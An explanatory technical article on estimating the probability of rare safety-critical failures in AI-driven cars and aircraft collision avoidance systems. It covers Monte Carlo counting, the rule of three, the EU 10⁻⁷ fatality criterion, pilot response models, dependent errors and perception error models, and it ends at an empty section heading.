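# Estimating Rare Safety-Critical Errors of AI-Driven Systems by Simulation and Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing

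## What is estimated, and why counting failures takes so many runs

Simulation-based safety estimation works out how often a machine will do something dangerous by running it, or a model of it, through many artificial situations. Engineers use it for automated cars, aircraft collision avoidance systems and other machines that AI partly controls. The worst failures of these machines are too rare to count in ordinary service, and provoking them would put people at risk. Some simulations model the whole machine in software, while hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the real onboard computer, sensor or actuator in real time against a simulated world.

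The obvious alternative to simulation is to drive the cars on real roads and count failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to cover that distance. Simulation removes the danger and much of the waiting, but the same statistics determine how many simulated miles are needed.

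### A car and a stopped vehicle

A car that comes up behind a stationary vehicle in its lane should slow down and stop. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, lists the same response for this event. How often will the car fail to do this?

To answer the question by simulation, an engineer needs a system under test, here the software that reads the car's sensors and works its brakes, and a simulated world that supplies the road, the stationary vehicle and the physics of braking. The engineer also needs a source of randomness, so that the runs differ, and a rule for deciding whether the safety-critical event, here a collision, has occurred.

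*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes how these parts work together. At each time step the simulated world is in some state. For example, the car might be 60 metres from the stopped vehicle and moving at 20 metres per second. The system receives an observation of that state, which may be wrong because sensors are imperfect, and chooses an action. The world moves to its next state, and the cycle repeats with the car nearer and possibly slower. Random inputs, or "disturbances", can enter through the observation, the action or the world's response. The Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other road users as examples. The failure rule applies to the whole trajectory, which is the record of the run from start to finish.

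The parts have to run together because the delay the car can tolerate depends on how hard it can brake. If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 33 metres to stop. That leaves 27 metres, or 1.3 seconds of travel, before braking must begin. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4, stopping takes 50 metres and the margin shrinks to half a second. A system that detects the obstacle one second late is therefore safe on the dry road but crashes on the wet one. Testing the perception software or the brakes alone would not reveal this. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, make the general point that a safety property belongs to the system and its surroundings jointly. They add that failures unfold over time, so the number of possible runs becomes enormous. A ten-second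 run at ten steps a second, with one random number per step for each of the three entry points, already uses 300 random numbers.

The failure rule needs as much care as the rest. Under the rule Corso and colleagues give, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. For cars, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) counted a run as dangerous if the smallest time-to-collision reached during it fell below a threshold. Thresholds of one second and zero will produce very different probabilities from the same simulator.

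The quantity to estimate is then p, the probability that a run drawn at random contains the event. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that p is a better target than proof of correct behaviour, because other drivers can cause a crash whatever the automated car does. For p to apply to the road, the simulator must produce each kind of run as often as it would occur there. Engineers build the distribution that sets these frequencies from data or expert judgement. O'Kelly and colleagues trained models of human drivers on videos of American highway traffic, and they concede that p is meaningful only to the extent that such a distribution can be estimated. If the simulated drivers are more polite than real ones, the estimate of p will be too low.

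### From one scenario to a rate per hour

A probability per run is an awkward number for anyone deciding whether to allow a car on the road. Regulators and the public think in hours, kilometres or trips. To get a rate per hour, an engineer multiplies the probability of the event in each scenario by how many times an hour the car meets that scenario, and adds up the results. If the target is deaths and not collisions, each term also needs the average number of deaths per collision:

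deaths per hour = Σ (encounters per hour × collisions per encounter × deaths per collision)

Some invented figures show how the sum behaves.

| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Collisions per encounter | Deaths per collision | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Another car cuts in | 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
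| Total | | | | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The pedestrian scenario occurs only once in ten hours but accounts for most of the deaths. Only the third column comes from running the system under test. If stopped vehicles actually appear four times an hour, the result in the first row doubles, no matter how many runs were used to estimate the 10⁻⁶. The scenarios must also cover everything the car encounters without counting any encounter twice, and a scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the sum.

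In return, the engineer can skip the uneventful driving. A car that meets two stopped vehicles an hour meets 60 million of them in 30 million hours on the road. Simulating those encounters at ten seconds each takes about 167,000 hours.

### Counting failures

The plainest way to find p is Monte Carlo simulation: draw N runs at random, count those that contain the event, and divide the count by N. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the standard analysis of how far off the answer is likely to be. Score each run 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent scores leaves the mean at p, so the estimate is unbiased, and divides the variance by N. The standard error is the square root of that variance, and dividing it by p gives the relative error:

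relative error = √((1 − p) / (N p)) ≈ 1 / √(N p) when p is small

N p is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures occur. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and ten thousand give 1%, whether they took a million runs or a trillion.

Solving the formula for N gives the number of runs needed for a chosen relative error δ, N = 1/(p δ²). For p = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 1%, that is 10⁶ × 10⁴, or 10¹⁰ runs. If each run covers ten seconds of driving, the total is about 3,200 years. O'Kelly and colleagues reported a simulator that ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a thousand processors would need about 39 days to test one version of the software in one scenario.

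Few decisions require a relative error as low as 1%, and accepting 10% reduces the number of runs a hundredfold. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a simple rule for 10% error, which is that estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems other than vehicles and aircraft. *SCARCE* (2026), which deals with events such as a language model getting past its safety filter, gives about 10⁷ model runs for a probability of 10⁻⁵. A probability of 10⁻⁹ would take about 10¹¹. Much of the research in this field goes into faster estimators, which make failures common in the simulator and then correct the estimate for that change.

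Plain counting has one great strength. As Beck and Zuev point out, its accuracy does not depend on how many random inputs a run contains or on how the failures are distributed among them. The 300 random numbers in the braking example therefore do not increase the number of runs needed. The formula is also the same whether failures come from one dense cluster of conditions or from a thousand scattered ones.

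With too few runs, counting failures can give an estimate that is either zero or far too high. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives a structural engineering example in which 96.7% of experiments with 4,000 samples each contained no failures, so their estimate was zero. At 16,000 samples, 70% of estimates were still zero. A single failure in 4,000 samples gives an estimate of 1/4,000, which was more than sixteen times the true probability, since even 64,000 samples would contain less than one failure on average. The estimator is unbiased only in the sense that the many zeros and the few large overestimates average out to the true probability, which is of little help to an engineer with a single experiment.

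### When no run fails

A clean record still limits how large p can be. If the event has probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an engineer wants the value of p at which such a record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n runs without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. Beck and Zuev's Bayesian treatment gives about the same bound. If every value of p is equally plausible before testing, then after n runs without a failure there is a 95% probability that p is below roughly 3/n.

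*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that fails on one input in ten thousand. Ten thousand random inputs would miss that failure 37% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% takes thirty thousand. The rule, which divides three by the failure rate, also reproduces a figure from the RAND report. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the RAND researchers found that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence, would take 275 million miles without a failure, which is three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

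### The European figure of 10⁻⁷

The best-known number of this kind in European law is 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, which appears in a footnote to Annex II of the 2022 regulation. Under the annex, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for an automated driving system. The footnote gives the number as an example, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, of "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" that "could be considered" for bringing such systems to market. The manufacturer "may use other metrics and method", provided it can demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

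So 10⁻⁷ is not a legal limit. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the European Commission's research centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) describe the footnote as "merely one example". They also accept deaths per kilometre, deaths per trip or qualitative criteria. They interpret the hours as hours of vehicle operation, so a bus that carries forty passengers for an hour adds one hour, not forty. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules chiefly for automated valet parking, did not change the footnote.

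Suppose a manufacturer adopts the figure anyway and tries to meet it by driving. The rule of three carries over to rates, because the chance of no death in T hours at a rate of λ per hour is e^(−λT), and this falls to 5% when λT is about 3. With λ = 10⁻⁷, that takes 30 million hours without a fatality. One car would need about 3,400 years. A thousand cars running day and night would need nearly three and a half, with no change to the software that might alter the rate. (Strictly, the formula applies to fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people.)

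Even a car that is safer than the criterion requires can fail such a test. A car with half the permitted fatality rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a fatality, and one with a tenth of that rate still fails about one time in four. The test can continue after one fatal crash, but the total required rises to about 47 million hours. These odds are the practical reason for using simulation, although the law sets conditions for the simulators that a manufacturer may rely on.

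### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

People often use "testing in simulation" for three different tasks, which Corso and colleagues define separately. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability. Failure probability estimation estimates p, the total probability of all failing sequences.

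Falsification suits systems that should never fail within their specified conditions, where a single failure refutes the claim of safety. It proves too little for cars. Speaking of city driving, Corso said in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), "You can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash." In the braking example, a lorry stopped just beyond a blind bend on black ice would be such a situation. An engineer can learn something from finding this case, but can't tell from it whether the case is worth worrying about.

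The most likely failure is a better guide to what needs fixing, but it can still be misleading about the overall risk. Suppose a car has one failing sequence with probability 10⁻⁷ and ten thousand others with probability 10⁻⁹ each. The first is a hundred times more likely than any other, but repairing it removes only about 1% of the total failure probability. Delecki and colleagues similarly criticise search methods for tending to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leaving the rest unexplored.

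Estimating p can also deliver the other two results. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues this for its own method, which collects failures as it runs and can then rank them by likelihood. This works only if a method finds failures, and plain Monte Carlo with too few runs finds none. Corso and colleagues reported that only one of the nine available tools they surveyed offered probability estimation.

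The results of a search for failures do not give the probability of failure. Suppose a search algorithm runs 1,000 simulations and produces 40 crashes. The crash probability is not 4%, because the algorithm steered towards crashes. Similarly, a million search runs without a crash do not give an upper bound of three in a million, because the rule of three assumes independent runs drawn from the distribution the car will face. Corso thinks that confidence in a system grows the longer such a search finds no failure. That is reasonable, but it does not quantify the confidence, and the Stanford AI Lab listed how sure anyone can be of safety when no failure has been found as an open question.

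## Error rates set by hand

Simulated altimeters, cameras, radios and pilots make no errors unless someone programs them to. Before the first run, an analyst must therefore decide how often each component errs and by how much. The resulting error model is a probability distribution over the component's errors, and it replaces the component in the simulation. Some analysts fit error models to recordings of the real component, but many have no suitable recordings and choose the numbers themselves.

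A NASA study gives an unusually open list of such choices. Thipphavong, in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, estimated the safety of a proposed air traffic control system in which computers on the ground would keep aircraft apart, and noted where the failure probabilities came from. Four of the entries show the range:

| Failure | Probability | Origin |
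|---|---|---|
| Aircraft gets no GPS position | 0.0005 | Earlier study |
| Onboard computer cannot produce the new route | 0.000097 | Proxy taken from an earlier study |
| Cockpit loudspeaker fails | 0.000001 | Assumed |
| Pilots fail to see and avoid the other aircraft | 0.30 | Earlier study |

Seven entries carry the label "assumed", and all seven have the same value, one in a million. Real components would hardly agree so well.

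Analysts also commonly take error rates from specifications. Standards for airborne collision avoidance systems, for example, require that 99.7% of the time, altimeter errors stay within 135 feet at sea level and 285 feet at 40,000 feet (Stroeve, 2023, *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*). An analyst who assumes a bell curve can treat those limits as three standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation 45 feet at sea level and 95 feet at 40,000 feet. But because the limits are requirements rather than measurements, most altimeters may do much better, and the limits don't show how large the remaining 0.3% of errors are.

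When a component is too new to have a service record, the analyst can start from data on a similar one. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives the example of an AI-driven warehouse robot. The model usually draws from the known distribution of picking times for conventional robots, but with a small probability ε it draws from a second distribution that produces extreme failures. Experts choose ε and revise it as incidents accumulate. The extreme behaviour in the model comes from judgement, and if only extreme failures do harm, the estimated risk is proportional to the experts' guess at ε.

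The simulation's result depends on all of these chosen rates. If θ is the full list of rates, the simulation estimates p(θ), the probability of the event given that list. More runs reduce the sampling error around p(θ) but don't move it closer to the probability in real service. For example, if an analyst assumes that cockpit loudspeakers fail one time in a million, enough runs will give a very precise estimate for that failure rate, even if the real rate is different.

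### Two aircraft on a collision course

Aviation has the longest experience with this kind of estimate. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off. Engineers wrote its logic as a large set of rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that an optimisation algorithm computed in advance from a probabilistic model of aircraft and pilots. Stroeve classifies that method as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to maximise a reward.

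Real mid-air collisions are too rare to use for comparing the two, so analysts simulate encounters and count near mid-air collisions (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet transport at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at today's 75 million hours a year.

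The encounters come from an encounter model, a probability distribution over the ways in which two aircraft approach each other. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, built one from nine months of data from more than 120 American radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. They searched the radar tracks for close encounters and extracted the altitude, speed, approach angle, turns and climbs from each. They then fitted a Bayesian network, a graph that records which variables depend on which. High-flying aircraft tend to be fast, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would produce encounters that never occur. The analyst can draw any number of new encounters from the network, each about a minute long.

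This part of the simulation is therefore much better supported than the failure rates in the NASA list. However, Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that their recordings contained few if any unmanned aircraft, and that anyone applying the model to drones should take special care. Developers still used encounter models of manned aircraft for the drone version of ACAS X because they lacked drone data.

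Analysts usually run each encounter twice, with and without the collision avoidance system, and report the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of 0.125) when one aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 (a ratio of 0.016) when both did and both crews followed its advice.

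The condition about the crews introduces another error model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, defines a standard pilot for these simulations. This pilot reacts five seconds after the first advisory and 2.5 seconds after any later one, then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the force of gravity (slightly more if the advice is to reverse direction or speed up). TCAS may give only 15 seconds' warning at low altitude. A pilot in level flight who waits five seconds and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute gains about 210 feet in that time. Each further second of delay reduces the gain by 25 feet, so a pilot who takes ten seconds to react gains less than 100 feet.

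TCAS also uses the five-second delay when it chooses an advisory, so a simulation with the standard pilot tests the system with the same pilot response it was designed for.

### Pilots who do not respond

Real pilots sometimes ignore the advice. The usual correction, which Stroeve describes, needs two sets of simulations. In the first, both crews always respond, which gives a near mid-air collision probability P₁₀₀. In the second, one crew never responds, which gives P₀. For a response rate R, the analyst then takes the weighted average:

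P_R = R P₁₀₀ + (1 − R) P₀

With invented values of P₁₀₀ = 0.002 and P₀ = 0.05, P_R is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068 if pilots respond 90% of the time. If they respond 62% of the time, P_R is 0.020, about three times as high, with the same aircraft and software.

Both rates have evidence behind them. The 62% comes from American radar recordings that Londner and Moss analysed in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018). Stroeve reports a European radar study and a worldwide survey of 3,800 pilots, both of which suggest a figure near 90%. A far lower one appears in *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, which cites another European radar study. Here is what each would do to the invented example:

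| Evidence | What counted as a response | R | P_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| European radar, 1,176 advisories | Some movement in the right direction after 8 seconds | 0.90 | 0.0068 |
| Pilot survey | Pilots' own accounts | 0.89 | 0.0073 |
| Same European radar data, climb and descend advisories only | As in the first row | 0.73 | 0.015 |
| American radar, climb and descend advisories, parallel landings excluded | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 0.62 | 0.020 |
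| European radar, 12 months, cited by IFATCA | Advisory followed correctly | 0.38 | 0.032 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how the studies defined a response (third column), not from differences between pilots. The first study included weak responses, which made up 31% of its cases. The last counted only correct responses, and found that in 34% of cases the aircraft moved in the opposite direction to the advice. The formula does not account for that behaviour, which may well be worse than doing nothing.

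It is also doubtful whether any of these rates applies to a real emergency. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories went to aircraft that were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Pilots who can see the other aircraft and know it is no threat have good reason not to respond. Encounters in which a collision is seconds away are too rare to provide a response rate, so analysts have to use judgement to estimate how the same pilots would act in them.

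The formula has a second gap, which is that it leaves out encounters where neither crew responds. If each crew responds independently with probability R, and P_N is the probability of a near mid-air collision when neither does, the full sum is:

P = R² P₁₀₀ + 2R(1 − R) P₀ + (1 − R)² P_N

P_N is 1 for encounters that would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acted. The invented example then gives 0.021 at a 90% response rate, three times the earlier answer, and 0.17 at 62%, eight times the earlier answer. The missing case is uncommon, but the system cannot help when it happens.

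### Stroeve's comparison of TCAS II and ACAS Xa

Stroeve's 2023 study tested how much these shortcuts matter. It compared TCAS II, which is now in service, with a development version of ACAS Xa, the form of ACAS X intended for airliners. Stroeve generated eight sets of 50,000 encounters. Without advice, the aircraft would have had a near mid-air collision in four sets, and in the other four they would have passed just too far apart to count as one. Within each group of four, one set had straight flight paths, one had turns, one had changes in vertical speed and one had both. Both aircraft always carried the same system.

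The conventional method runs each encounter once, with perfect sensors and standard pilots, and accounts for altimeter error afterwards. For example, two simulated aircraft might pass 300 feet apart vertically. At the altitude Stroeve used, each aircraft's altimeter error has a standard deviation of about 54 feet, so the combined error has a standard deviation of about 76 feet. The analyst calculates a probability of about 0.4% that the combined error would put the true separation below 100 feet, then averages these probabilities over all the encounters.

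Stroeve put the errors inside the simulation instead, where they could affect the advice. Each encounter ran 20 times with newly drawn errors in altitude, range and bearing, making a million runs per set. Some scenarios also randomised whether, how quickly and how forcefully the pilots responded. A million runs took only three to seven hours on a desktop computer.

For the same altimeter errors, the conventional estimates were 5% to 8% too low for TCAS II and 9% to 39% too low for ACAS Xa. The straight flight paths produced too few near mid-air collisions for a useful comparison. The 39% is less certain than the other figures because it comes from a set where only 66 of a million runs ended in a near mid-air collision.

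The shortcut fails because an altimeter error can change the advice. In one encounter on straight paths, with only one crew responding, TCAS II advised that crew to level off and climb in one run, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart. In another run, with slightly different sensor errors, it advised the same crew to keep descending, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart. The difference is more than 17 times the standard deviation of the error that the conventional method would have added at the end. Of the 20 runs of this encounter, 13 ended in a near mid-air collision with TCAS II and five with ACAS Xa.

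Pilots mattered more than sensors, though. The table gives the number of near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters for the hardest set, in which aircraft both turned and changed vertical speed.

| Errors included | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Sensor errors, standard pilots | 39 | 34 |
| Sensor errors, pilots always respond but with varying delay and force | 46 | 49 |
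| As above, but 10% ignore the first advisory and may change their minds later | 76 | 95 |
| As above, but pilots who ignore the first advisory ignore all of them | 195 | 211 |

Pilot behaviour typically contributed most to the remaining risk, followed by encounter type and then sensor errors. Which system had the lower risk depended on the pilot model. In this set, ACAS Xa had the lower risk with standard pilots and the higher risk with all three variable pilot models, although it mostly had the lower risk in the simpler encounters. Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is safer, because the encounters came from uniform distributions and not from a model of real airspace, where straight paths are far more common.

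The last row can also be used to check the formula for pilot response. With Stroeve's values for TCAS II and a response rate of 90%, the usual formula gives 69 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, while the simulation gives 195. The version of the formula that includes encounters where neither crew responds gives 192. For straight flight paths, the usual formula gives about 5, while the simulation gives 111.

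### Errors that arrive together

Even that longer formula assumes the two crews are independent. This assumption makes the estimate far less accurate when an analyst applies it to a long series of errors.

In the example of the car approaching a stopped vehicle, suppose the detector is right in 99% of camera frames and the car will crash only if the detector misses the vehicle in 20 frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if the detector misses the vehicle in every frame of one encounter in 10,000, perhaps because the sun is low or the vehicle has an unusual shape, the probability is about 10⁻⁴. Over the 60 million encounters in 30 million hours of driving, the expected number of such failures is effectively zero in the first case and 6,000 in the second.

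A frame-by-frame accuracy test would barely reveal the difference, since the blind encounters raise the overall miss rate only from 1% to about 1.01%. If all the misses of a 99% accurate detector fell in the same encounters, it would be blind in one encounter in 100, rather than one in 10,000. An accuracy of 99% is therefore compatible with any probability of a blind encounter from practically zero to 10⁻².

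A common cause is a single condition that disables several things at once, and Thipphavong's study contains a clear case. The proposed system had four layers of protection: a ground computer looking up to 20 minutes ahead, a simpler ground computer for the last three minutes, TCAS, and the pilots watching for other aircraft. Thipphavong used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could produce it, and identified five such combinations. In one, both ground computers detect the conflict but neither can find or deliver a solution, and TCAS and the pilots also fail. Its estimated probability was 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁴. In another, the ground loses track of an aircraft, and TCAS and the pilots then fail. Its estimated probability was 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, about 700,000 times as high and over 90% of the total risk. Both ground computers and TCAS rely on the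 aircraft's transponder, the radio that reports its position, so a transponder failure can disable three of the four layers.

People's errors can also be dependent because the same circumstances affect their decisions. In Londner and Moss's recordings, the probability that a crew responded ranged from 4% to almost 100% depending on the situation. It was lowest when aircraft descending towards parallel runways received an order to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing. Suppose crews always respond in half of all encounters and respond only 20% of the time in the other half. The average response rate is 60%, and an analyst who uses it everywhere will expect neither crew to respond in 0.4², or 16%, of encounters. The true figure is half of 0.8², or 32%. When Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters both ways, the single average rate gave a lower estimate of collision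 risk than rates that varied with the situation.

An analyst who suspects that component errors are dependent can model the dependence. The simplest way is to draw the common cause first, for example whether the sun is low, and then draw each component's errors given that condition. Perrier suggests copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing them. Without data on joint failures, the analyst has to choose the copula by hand, and two copulas that give the same correlation in ordinary operation can differ greatly in how often extreme failures coincide.

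### Varying the numbers and bounding them

Nobody knows the true error rates, but analysts can use sensitivity analysis to find out which ones matter. They change an assumed rate, repeat the simulation and record how much the result changes. This takes many runs, which can be slow. Each run of Thipphavong's plain Monte Carlo simulation, with ten billion trials, took almost 16 hours.

The fault tree made a faster calculation possible. For the combination that begins with a lost aircraft, a first simulation estimated how often ground tracking lost an aircraft and saved those cases. A second simulation started from the saved cases and estimated how often TCAS and the pilots then failed too. Multiplying the two results gives the probability of the whole combination. Nine small simulations covered all five combinations, and the whole calculation took about an hour. Its estimate was 11% higher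 than the plain simulation's. Some of that gap could be chance, since the plain simulation recorded only 262 near mid-air collisions, which implies a relative error of about 6%.

With the original numbers, the average time between near mid-air collisions was 87 years. The changes had very uneven effects:

| Change to the assumed numbers | Years between near mid-air collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
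| Loudspeaker failure rate × 10 or × 100 | 70 to 100 |
| Transponder failure rate × 10 | 53 |
| Transponder failure rate × 100 | 3 |
| Pilots fail to see and avoid 50% of the time, not 30% | 46 |
| Failure to detect a conflict × 1.1 | 72 |
| Failure to detect a conflict × 1.2 | 45 |

The guess about loudspeakers has little effect on the estimated risk, but the transponder figure should be measured properly. The last two rows are more surprising, because a 20% change in one kind of error nearly doubles the risk, probably through compounding. The ground computers check for conflicts every 30 seconds over eight minutes, so they have 16 chances to detect one. If each check is 20% more likely to fail, the probability that all 16 fail rises by a factor of 1.2¹⁶, or about 18. Similarly, if the car detector's miss rate is 2% instead of 1%, the probability of 20 independent misses is a million times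 higher. Assuming independence over many steps makes the estimate both very small and extremely sensitive to the assumed rate.

Changing one error rate at a time doesn't show the effect of dependence that the model leaves out. If the model treats two components as independent, no setting of their individual rates will make their failures correlated.

A more cautious approach is to replace each uncertain rate with an upper limit, which sometimes gives an upper limit on the risk. If either of two failures is enough to cause an accident, the accident probability is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the failures are related. If both must happen, the safe limit is the smaller of the two probabilities. For example, two sensors that each fail at most once in a thousand times may fail together as often as once in a thousand times. Multiplying the two rates to get one in a million assumes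 that the failures are independent.

In a simulation loop, upper limits on the errors bound the risk only if larger errors always make the outcome worse, and Stroeve found cases where they do not. Adding range and bearing errors to the altimeter errors reduced the rate of near mid-air collisions with ACAS Xa in the hardest encounters from 40 to 34 per 10,000, apparently because the disturbed measurements more often led to better advice. Including those errors as a precaution would therefore have lowered the risk estimate.

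Stroeve's follow-up paper, *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* (2025), gives another example. Two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa pass 659 feet apart vertically if both crews respond in the standard way, and 450 feet apart if one crew does nothing. In one run where that crew responds slowly, the aircraft have a near mid-air collision. The system has already issued a climb instruction to the other aircraft, and it reverses its advice just as the late crew begins to follow its first instruction. An analyst who tested only the standard response and no response, which look like the best and worst cases, would have concluded that this encounter was safe.

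Assumed errors can also influence the design of the system. Developers of ACAS X repeatedly simulated it and used the results to adjust the rewards that determine its table of advice. Stroeve suspects that they may have tuned it to simulations that added altimeter errors only at the end, which would explain why the conventional estimates were further off for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II, whose rules were less closely optimised. That explanation is unproven. Stroeve recommends that the final safety test use error models that the designers did not use, which makes sense either way because a system tuned to one set of assumptions will tend to do well on a test that repeats them.

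## Error models learned from data

For a car's cameras and lidars (laser distance sensors), engineers can often measure the errors instead of assuming them. They run the real perception software on sensor recordings in which people have labelled the true position of each nearby object, then compare its output with the labels. They fit a probability distribution to the resulting errors. This distribution, called a perception error model, replaces both the sensors and the perception software in the simulation.

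Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define the idea with one equation:

perceived world = true world + error, or W̃ = W + E

In the equation W̃ = W + E, W is the list of objects around the car with their true positions, W̃ is the list that the driving software receives, and E is the error. The plus sign is shorthand, because E can add or remove objects as well as move them. The simulator has the exact W, so at each time step the error model turns W into W̃, and the real driving software uses W̃ to steer and brake.

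The alternative to an error model is to generate artificial camera images and lidar signals and run the real perception software on them. This takes far more computing and helps only if the software makes the same mistakes on artificial data as on real data. In a study of automatic braking, Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that photorealistic images are unnecessary if the errors reaching the driving software have the right distribution. Getting that distribution right is difficult.

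### Fitting the model

Piazzoni and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and is labelled twice a second. They replayed the recordings through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and matched each perceived object to a labelled one within 10 metres. They counted a labelled object without a match as a miss.

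The error model depends on the rule used to match perceived objects to real ones. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, required the overlap between the perceived and true outlines to be more than half of their combined extent. If the software reports a car three metres ahead of its true position, this counts as a detection with a position error under the 10-metre rule, but as a miss and a false detection under the overlap rule.

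Errors also depend on conditions, so Piazzoni and colleagues divided the car's surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, then subdivided these by four levels of object visibility. They fitted seven numbers for each cell. Two are the chances of detecting an object, one for when the software detected it at the previous step and one for when it did not. The other five describe a bell curve for the errors in distance and direction.

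The detection probabilities are estimated by counting. If, in one cell, the software missed an object 200 times and in 150 of those cases missed it again at the next step, the fitted probability that a miss continues is 150/200, or 0.75. In the simulation, the model looks up the cell for each object, randomly draws whether the software detects it, and if so draws a position error.

A grid reaching 100 metres has 480 cells and 3,360 numbers to fit, and some cells will contain few examples or none. The researchers therefore pulled each cell's values towards those of its neighbours, more strongly where data were scarce. An empty cell takes the average of its neighbours.

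An engineer without suitable recordings can set the effect of occlusion by rule. *CoPEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2022) sets the chance of detection equal to the visible share of the object, so a pedestrian who is 30% visible behind a truck has a 30% chance of being detected. It also models delayed messages from roadside sensors by giving the driving software the scene as it was up to 1.5 seconds earlier.

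### Errors that last

The chance that a miss continues into the next frame can matter more than the overall miss rate. If the detector that misses 1% of frames missed them independently, 20 misses in a row would practically never happen. If each miss instead continues into the next frame with probability 0.9, the average gap lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 frames, and 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, of gaps last at least 20 frames. For the overall miss rate to stay at 1%, a gap must begin about once in 1,000 frames. A gap of at least 20 frames then begins about once in 7,400 frames, or every 12 minutes at ten frames a second.

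Short gaps in detection often have no effect on how driving software behaves, because a component called a tracker keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead. Eight consecutive misses would have no effect, but after nine the tracker drops the car, and five more misses lead to a crash.

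A detection gap can also have effects after it ends. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the vehicle ahead temporarily vanished from the car's perception. Disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle ahead had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Deliberate attacks caused these gaps, so the 27.3% indicates how harmful such gaps are, not how often they occur naturally.

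### Three sensor setups in simulation

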